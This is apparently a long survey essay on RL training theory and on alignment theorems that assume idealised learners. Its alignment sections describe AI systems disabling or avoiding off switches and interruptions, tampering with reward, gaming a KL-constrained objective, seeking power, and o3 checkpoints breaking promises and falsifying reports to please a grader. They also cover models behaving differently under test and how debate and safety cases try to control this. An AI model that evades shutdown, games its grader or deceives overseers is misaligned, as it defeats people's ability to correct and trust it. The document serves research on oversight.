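These targets stay the same while the trainer changes. If V is exact and the model can represent the best policy, that policy minimizes the loss even though the answers came from the older sampler. The data still have to include the relevant answers, because the loss can't correct an answer the sampler never produces.

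OAPL beat a version of GRPO that uses importance weights on three mathematics competitions, even though OAPL's sampler received updated parameters only every 50 steps and GRPO's was never more than one step behind. In a coding experiment with a lag of about 400 updates, OAPL matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a form of GRPO, using about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, and they chose the best of four OAPL checkpoints, so the match is less certain than the savings in data. Still, the results show that training for reasoning doesn't always need data from the current policy. The requirement comes from the policy gradient, and a method with a different objective can avoid it.

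### DAgger and compounding errors

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a learner to predict the expert's actions in situations the expert encountered. Suppose a learner copies a driver for 100 steps and has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step while it stays on the road. If a mistake takes it off the road for good and every later step counts as another mistake, it averages about 4.9 mistakes per drive. If it could recover at once, it would average only 0.1. Its error rate on the expert's data is 0.1% in both cases.

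*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, which collects training data by running the learner's current policy. An expert labels the correct action in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The process then repeats.

If a policy's error rate is ε in the situations the expert encounters, its extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. If the rate is ε in the situations the policy itself reaches, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In the driving example, the first bound is 10 and the second is 0.1 if u = 1. If the expert can't recover from a mistake either, u can be as large as T, which makes the second bound as large as the first.

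DAgger's guarantee comes from a regret bound. If the learner's average regret over the rounds approaches zero, one of its policies must do nearly as well on its own situations as the best single policy does on the combined data. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have, and the bound is useful only if some available policy can imitate the expert well. In the original experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

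### The teacher grades every token

The same idea has returned as on-policy distillation, in which a small language model writes answers and a stronger one grades every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* names DAgger as an inspiration. The training penalizes the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, so the student receives feedback throughout an answer instead of one reward at the end. It also quotes these results from the team behind Qwen3, a family of language models, on AIME 2024:

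| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines raised a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on the model's own answers with more than ten specialized teachers.

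DAgger's theorem does not directly cover these systems because they use a different loss and usually train on fresh answers instead of all the data collected so far. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the better bound also requires a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes and a student that can learn from the teacher's guidance.

The teacher's ability to recover may not be enough. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examined situations where student agents disagreed most with their teacher. In every environment, the teacher finished the task more often when it took over than the student did. The teacher could therefore still act well in situations where many researchers had assumed its token scores failed because the student had strayed too far.

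Combining teachers adds another difficulty, because one misleading teacher can almost eliminate a correct answer. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this form of KL divergence leads the student to a geometric average of its teachers' probabilities, whereas imitating their answers leads to an ordinary average. If one teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and an equally weighted teacher gives it 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 45%. The geometric average, rescaled so that right and wrong answers sum to 100%, is about 3%.

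### Plain imitation is better than its old bound

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra found that earlier theory had exaggerated the weakness of behavior cloning. The older analysis counted wrong actions, while theirs used the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a learner for giving the expert's actions a low probability. Language models are already trained with this loss.

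The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task if the expert is deterministic, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the same network handles every step. The older bound grew with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on the new bound without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled for length, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow as tasks got longer.

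A small student, however, may be unable to represent a large teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then compound even with the logarithmic loss. These errors are avoidable in principle, but efficient algorithms can reduce them only to a limited extent.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, attribute the advantage of interaction to what the learner has to represent. Their method, OVI, queries the expert about situations the learner reaches, and the learner only has to represent the expert's value function, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. They also prove that no method can get the same guarantee from a fixed set of demonstrations if the only assumption is that the learner can represent this value function. On simulated control tasks, OVI beat both behavior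 cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

This gives developers a reason to use interaction when a small model learns from a large one, but not the one Ross and colleagues gave. OVI's guarantee doesn't extend to DAgger or current forms of on-policy distillation, because those methods imitate the expert's choices directly, while OVI learns from estimated values.

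### The four questions for on-policy data

Language-model developers rarely meet the policy gradient's premise exactly. They can remove the numerical mismatch by accepting slower generation, but asynchronous training still leaves them with stale data. DAgger needs an expert who is always available, which is easier to arrange when the expert is another language model.

Policy gradients are standard in training language models to reason. Developers usually clip the probability ratios or cap the importance weights, which reduces variance but corrects only approximately for data from a different policy. They also use DAgger's central idea, which is to train on the states the learner itself reaches, but with a different loss and without DAgger's guarantee.

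Many policy gradient runs improve despite the mismatch, while others collapse. On-policy distillation has raised scores with much less compute than reinforcement learning, but those scores don't measure how errors grow with answer length.

The numerical mismatch went largely unnoticed until 2025, when Yao and colleagues reported that two widely used programs gave different probabilities with identical weights. Developers could have found it by recording both sets of probabilities. An obvious collapse in reward can still look like the result of a badly chosen setting, especially when the KL estimates stay flat.

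## Alignment theorems that assume an ideal learner

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Several of its theorems assume a learner that has converged to the best policy, holds correct beliefs about what people want, or plays a game optimally. They establish whether such a learner would let people switch it off, stay close to behavior they trust, or answer honestly. Trained networks rarely meet these assumptions, so the value of each result depends on what happens when the learner falls short of them.

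### Interrupting a learner without teaching it to resist

Operators sometimes have to stop a robot mid-task, and if this lowers its reward, the robot may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example with two states and a discount factor γ of 0.5. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action b earns 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, a also earns 1, but an operator may force the learner to take b, which earns nothing there.

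Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 2 and always taking b is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, always taking a is worth less than 1.75. A learner that treats the interruptions as part of its task will therefore stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property because its target uses the best next action, even if the operator forced a different one. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses the next action the learner actually took, so forced actions can lower its value estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but becomes so if its update replaces the forced action with one drawn from the learner's own policy.

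These proofs assume the usual conditions for convergence, including a finite table and infinitely many tries of every action in every state. An operator who always interrupted in some state would prevent those tries, so the button has to fail occasionally. Under one schedule in the paper, the chance that a press has no effect shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. With a constant of 1, that chance would still be about 7% after a million steps.

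*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on neural networks. A robot in a small warehouse earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The shortest path crosses a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot until the episode ends. The robot can disable the interruptions by taking a longer path that crosses a button.

The on-policy learner, A2C, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, the off-policy descendant of DQN, did not. Rainbow's result depended on details of the code. Leike and colleagues had to make it learn from the action that the interruption forced, not from the one it had proposed. They had also turned off its multi-step returns, which would have made it partly on-policy.

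Safe interruptibility held when a neural network replaced the table, at least in one small grid with a carefully adjusted program. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. These algorithms include the policy gradient methods that developers use to train language models.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) approached the problem through the robot's beliefs instead of its learning rule. The robot's goal is to benefit a person, but it is unsure how much an action would be worth to them. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait, so the person can switch it off.

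Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot leaves the switch alone and waits for a person who always chooses correctly, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the average rises to 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

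The robot's incentive to wait disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, which is less than 4 once e exceeds one-third. The robot would then do better, by its own estimate, to disable the switch. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. Disabling the switch can be the right response. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

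To study imperfect people, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that such assumptions are typically unrealistic. It finds that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

### A sign error in the reward

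The off-switch theorem also assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it doesn't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general form of the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals from their behavior.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. The two values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person, because it expects either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In 5% of all cases, the person therefore loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative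 whatever the person does.

An off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot expects more from continuing than from obeying. If the programmer hard-codes obedience, the person can earn 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route that avoids the switch, the average becomes negative again.

One proposed remedy gives the robot a reward for shutting down that exactly equals the reward it expected from continuing. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the switch lowers the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward slightly, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

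People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, but the off-switch theorem does not cover mistakes in the robot's model of human preferences. Carey argues for systems that shut down on command as long as one small, verified module works. The theorem requires the whole reward model and all the robot's starting beliefs to be right.

### Proofs about corrigible agents

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down, and does not try to influence whether they do. In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out formal criteria for corrigibility. Later proofs show which kinds of agent can meet such criteria and under what conditions.

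*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent handles shutdown requests correctly under four conditions. Three of them are that the agent can control its own shutdown, the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent knows everything the person has observed. That last requirement would be hard to guarantee for a deployed system, where an operator may request a shutdown because of something the system can't see.

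Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins by proving that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, one action shuts the agent down, with zero reward from then on, and another tampers with the reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward. Suppose normal rewards are at most 1 per step, the constant is 2.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Doing the task perfectly is worth at most 10, shutting down is worth 0, and tampering is worth about 19, so an agent that maximizes its discounted reward will tamper.

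Giving the agent several separate reward functions in a strict order of priority removes the conflict in the example. The agent first rules out actions that score badly on safety, including tampering and resisting shutdown, and only then considers the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh a safety violation.

Someone still has to train a system with this structure. The order of priority protects the off switch only if the network that scores safety detects actions that would disable the switch and the agent chooses its actions by these scores. A language model trained on one combined reward lacks this structure, so the positive results don't apply to it.

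### Staying close to a model people trust

If nobody can write down a safe reward, a developer can try to limit how far the agent moves from a policy that people already trust. RLHF does this by penalizing KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model only imitates people, so this penalty is less reassuring than a penalty on divergence from the trusted policy itself, which would be infinite for any action that the trusted policy never takes.

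Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain why an agent that stays close to an imitator of people can still be far from people. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from people to imitator is then only 0.01, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people. Training the imitator reduces the divergence from people to imitator, but safety depends on the divergence from agent to people.

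Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that no computer can run. It considers every program that could explain the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that describes how people behave, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and reward-maximizing behavior afterward. Both fit the data equally well before the event, so the predictor can't rule out the longer one.

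If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program has 2⁻³⁰ of the shorter one's weight. An agent can then switch to maximizing reward with a one-time increase in KL divergence of about 21 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), however long it runs afterwards. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They used PPO to train an agent to play the teacher in a conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The reward was a program's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation had a fixed limit.

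With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

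Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, silence was the natural continuation and added almost no divergence. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, although the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who watches only that average could miss a complete change in behavior.

The experiment has only six usable runs and one unusual reward, and the behavior it produced, a teacher staying silent, isn't dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also note that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm their claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple. It does show that small departures from a real language model can be enough to produce behavior that people would almost never choose.

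One proposal is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. If three plausible models assign an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0, the pessimistic imitator assigns it 0. The probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, limiting how far the agent diverges from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting how far it diverges from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

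### Power is useful for most goals

A theorem about ideal learners can also be a warning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the average reward an optimal policy could earn if the reward function were still unknown.

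Suppose an agent can end up in any of three states and stay there forever. One of them is "shut down," which the agent can't leave. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With a thousand possible end states, shutdown would be best in one assignment in a thousand.

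Turner and colleagues prove that in finite Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more outcomes within reach. The symmetry condition requires, roughly, that one set of outcomes contain a copy of another, and irregular randomness in the environment can make this hard to meet. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

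"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states. Developers don't choose rewards at random, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real reward favors avoiding shutdown. The theorem also covers only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

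Turner later raised a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the resulting policy may follow habits or pursue goals other than reward. If a learner has never pressed a button that gives it reward, that behavior has never been reinforced, so the learner won't necessarily try to press it.

Convergence theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the best policy for its reward, but only under certain conditions. The theorem for Q-learning, for example, requires the learner to try every action infinitely often. Turner argues that if such a guarantee held for people, a learning algorithm could force anyone to become a drug addict. Trying every action would include taking the drug, but a person who foresees addiction can refuse to start. A capable learner could avoid some actions in the same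 way.

### A model that follows its grader

Experiments can partly answer whether trained models pursue reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports measurements from Apollo Research and OpenAI on four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3. All four came from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

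A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer as long as the grader and developer prefer the same behavior. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of model by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents which said, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If the model's code changed to match the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader.

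They made 36 such copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding habits and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader than earlier ones. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

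A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

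The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model had an incentive to falsify a report.

The increase across training was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. All the checkpoints came from one run, and the method can't guarantee that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known authority. Their method usually identified the correct authority, but a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets.

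These results are compatible with Turner's point that training doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues reward. But they are a reason not to rely on that point for reassurance, because more reinforcement learning made the model in this run more sensitive to its grader. They also don't establish the premise of the power-seeking theorem, since breaking a promise to pass a test is far from following the optimal policy in every state.

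### What an honest debater can prove

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a far less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks a single written argument can settle problems in NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller.

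A long sum illustrates how debate saves the judge work. Alice states the total of about a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice must split her total into subtotals for the two halves, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this for 20 rounds, until one number is left for the judge to check. If Alice's original total was wrong, at least one of her subtotals must be wrong at every round, so Bob will always expose the error if he can do the sums.

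The debate theorem describes the game's equilibrium, where both debaters play as well as possible. It doesn't show that training will reach that equilibrium. KataGo, a Go program trained through self-play, lost to a weak adversary, which shows that self-play can end up far from equilibrium.

The original version of debate also fails if Bob knows that a total is wrong but can't calculate the halves. A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking a false claim into many plausible steps, so that neither side can find the mistake. Early experiments with debate produced such obfuscated arguments unintentionally.

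*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only has to assign each part a probability of being true. Alice can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and Bob suspects a mistake somewhere. If he gives each step a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Bob can therefore express his doubt without locating the mistake, and Alice gains nothing from challenging a step unless she knows something about it that Bob doesn't.

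The paper proves that an honest estimator can win against any false argument from a dishonest prover. For an honest prover to win with a true claim, the argument must also be stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. Otherwise, debate may reject true answers, but it should not accept false ones. Even honest debaters may cause harm in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they can follow the rules and still reveal information in the transcript that should have stayed private.

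### From debate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues built one around debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They describe it as the first to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence. The argument has four main steps, three of which depend on how well the system learns:

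| Step in the argument | What it requires of the learner |
|---|---|
| Training has made the system good at debate | Exploration thorough enough to find the best arguments, and a result close to equilibrium |
| A system that is good at debate is mostly honest | Debate theorems that hold for debaters with limited computing power |
| The system stays honest in deployment | Continued training with low regret |
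| A few dishonest answers can't cause great harm | Nothing, because this depends on how people use the system |

Exploration matters because training can reward only the arguments a system tries. If the system never produces the argument that would expose a lie, it can't learn to use that argument. Random exploration often works in games, but that is weak evidence that it will find good arguments on difficult research questions, where useful ones may be very rare.

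It is hard to measure how close a system is to equilibrium. For a language model, as for a Go program, researchers can only search for weaknesses, and finding none would not prove that none exist. Buhl and colleagues also say it is unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power, as all real ones do.

Low regret allows occasional failures. If regret grows as √T, a system that answers a million questions could give about a thousand dishonest answers, ignoring constants. Buhl and colleagues therefore concentrate on low-stakes uses, where a few bad actions cannot cause severe harm.

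### The four questions for alignment theorems

Developers can't check most of these premises. They can look up a program's step size, but they can't reliably tell whether a network's beliefs about human preferences are correct or whether a debater is close to equilibrium.

Some of the algorithms are widely used, though usually not because of these theorems. Developers chose Q-learning for its performance and use KL penalties mainly to limit over-optimization. The pessimistic imitator has not been implemented.

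Rainbow's indifference to interruptions is the clearest case of a trained network showing a property that the theorems guarantee. The evidence on power-seeking is indirect because it concerns following a grader, which is not the same as seeking power.

Researchers mostly stated the idealized premises of these theorems openly, and critics such as Carey soon worked out what happens when those premises don't hold. Failures in a deployed model would be harder to notice, because a model that follows its grader and a model that shares the developer's aims both pass every test in which the grader rewards what the developer wants.

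## Whether the record counts against theorems in safety arguments

A developer who wants to show that an AI system is safe could cite a theorem. The history of deep reinforcement learning suggests an argument against giving that citation much weight:

1. Researchers proved most guarantees for idealized learners. Once practitioners replaced tables with neural networks, the guarantees seldom held as stated.
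2. Many alignment theorems have premises of the same kind, such as an optimal policy or a game at equilibrium.
3. Deep reinforcement learning needed only useful algorithms, but a safety case needs the promised property itself.
4. A theorem should therefore carry weight in a safety case only where someone has checked its premises on the actual system.

The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm when a theorem's premises hold, plus the chance that they fail. If a theorem limits the risk to one in a million when its premises hold, but there is a 5% chance that they fail, the total risk could be just over 5%. Tightening the theorem's limit to one in a billion would barely change that figure, whereas a test that reduced the chance of failed premises to 1% would lower it to just over 1%.

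When a theorem's premises fail for a system, we lose a reason for confidence in its safety, but the failure is not evidence that the system is dangerous. The system can still be safe, just as DQN could play Atari games without meeting the conditions for convergence.

### How representative the failures are

Nobody has taken a random sample of theorems and counted how many still held after the move to neural networks. Researchers mostly examine popular algorithms that behave strangely, and have little reason to write about one that behaves as proved. Failures are therefore probably overrepresented in the literature.

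Some guarantees held, including those for the limit hold'em strategy, shields with a correct model, and estimates from randomized logs. In these cases people could check or control what mattered, without having to assume that a network had learned what a proof implied it would. These exceptions weaken the claim that guarantees seldom hold, but they support requiring checks.

Theorists also predicted some real problems. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published their two-state example of divergence two decades before van Hasselt and colleagues found impossible value estimates on Atari games. Worst-case bounds, like the one for Freeway, were much poorer predictors. A counterexample doesn't show that a failure is common, but proving that it can happen is still useful in a safety case because it gives a reason to run a test.

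### Checking the output instead of the learner

The claim that alignment theorems share the old premises is weakest for proposals that don't rely on training. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of these in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). An AI system proposes a plan or a program, and a separate verifier checks it before anyone uses it. The verifier needs a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes, and a world model, which describes what the plan would do. The verifier then proves that the plan meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it won't.

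Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is correct, whoever or whatever suggested it. Similarly, readers of the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained the model that found it.

However, a plan for a hospital or a laboratory needs a model of the physical world, unlike a mathematical proof. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that nobody has models of biology or society complete enough for strong proofs about them. For instance, a proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a model of how the human body responds to it. The critics argue that the doubtful premise is now about the world model instead of the learner.

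Defenders can reply that this is an improvement, because engineers can inspect a world model in advance, just as they can inspect the model a shield uses. The world model may need to cover only a narrow task, such as running a power grid, and it can represent uncertainty instead of giving a single prediction.

Even with a good world model, a capable system searches through many plans, and the search may favor the ones that the model misjudges. If the model wrongly approves one plan in 100,000 and the system considers a million, about ten dangerous plans will pass. Those ten may look unusually good, just as answers that exploit a reward model's errors get unusually high scores. In that case, testing the world model on ordinary plans would underestimate its error rate on the plans that the system chooses.

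### Reward is easy to see, but some harm is not

The success of deep reinforcement learning is an objection to demanding guarantees. Engineers got good results from PPO while violating nearly every premise behind it, so perhaps they can align AI systems in the same way, by trying methods and keeping those that work.

The usual reply is that engineers could see whether PPO worked, because they could check the reward after every episode, and a failed run wasted only time and computing power. Rare harm is harder to detect. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent uses without one. Even that result could be misleading if the model can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

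This reply doesn't apply to every alignment problem. Over-optimization and the drop in refusals under DPO were frequent and easy to measure once someone looked, so trial and error can address them. Experimenters can also reveal some hidden tendencies, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. A safety case needs more than a good track record mainly when the potential harms are rare, irreversible or absent from tests.

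### The case for theory, for experiments and for both

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda puts theory first because experiments cover only existing systems, and one needs a theory to know which results will carry over to more capable ones. On this view, the record of failed premises can be a reason to prove better theorems. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, for example, drops the common premise that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the whole environment correctly, and allows hypotheses that describe only part of it. Suppose a learner has to predict a long sequence in which every second digit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern it can represent. It can use the hypothesis "every second digit is 0" and plan for the worst case on the other digits. Allowing partial hypotheses makes the premises more realistic, but today's neural networks don't learn this way.

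Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed using a cautious predictor to block dangerous actions. Suppose three theories fit the evidence, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and put the chance that an action will cause harm at 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The weighted average is about 2.3%, but a guard that uses the most pessimistic plausible theory would take the 40% figure and block the action. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the guard never underestimates the risk. A developer would still have to show that the true theory is one of those considered and that a neural network has estimated the probabilities well enough not to exclude it.

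Experimenters at AI companies can answer that testing the finished model includes everything a proof leaves out, such as rounding errors, stale data and the code details that mattered so much for PPO. A test also needs no assumption about how the model came to behave as it does. But the result may not hold in a new situation or for a new model. Apollo Research says in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations are its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do."

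Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have tried to combine the two approaches, most explicitly in the debate safety case. Nobody can directly test whether a system is honest about questions that people can't answer. The debate theorems would replace the question of honesty with questions about exploration and equilibrium. This helps only if the new questions are easier to answer, which is doubtful for equilibrium.

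A theorem is therefore most useful when its premises are easier to check than its conclusion. The premises needn't hold exactly, as long as the theorem shows how much an error in them changes the result. If a bound grows by one percentage point for each percentage point of measurement error, a developer can measure the error and add it to the bound. The developer can't make this correction if the theorem requires exact optimality.

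### What safety cases currently ask for

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

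OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines mainly concern evidence and procedures. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Developers should look for flawed training environments that a model could exploit, and track whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report, the training team has to respond, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

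Such a case could include a theorem, and the dissenting report would be a natural place to question the theorem's premises. But the automatic pause works only if a monitor raises an alert. In the experiments on sampler mismatch, the KL estimates stayed flat while the reward fell, so a monitor based on them would not have triggered the pause.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety in older industries, criticize AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to release a finished system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they want the work to begin earlier. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety," a formality that approves decisions already made.

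Feakins and colleagues also object to diagrams that connect a claim directly to evidence without an argument. A theorem can sometimes supply that argument, but on their view of a safety case, developers would need to check the theorem's premises throughout the system's life. If a proof assumes that training data comes from the current policy, for example, the developer would need to check that assumption again when switching to a faster sampler.

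*Assurance 2.0*, a method for building and examining safety cases, explicitly requires a reviewer to confirm that each theory suits the context and that the developer has met its conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applied the method to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They skipped the check of outside theories because the safety case cited none.

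They did examine the argument's unstated theory that a misaligned AI would need an understanding of its situation and stealth on par with the best humans to cause severe harm. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

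The CrowdStrike case is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that someone could cause such damage on purpose without attracting attention first. But they show that ordinary controls can let a single disastrous change through, which is enough to cast doubt on the theory. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had supported the theory with a brief analogy to human employees instead of detailed threat modeling, so even a safety case without theorems can depend on an untested general claim.

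### A theory of what training makes more common

Theorems about ideal learners usually describe the end of training. A newer line of theory is meant to predict how a model's behavior changes during training. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait could be anything from a writing habit to deception. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several training pipelines.

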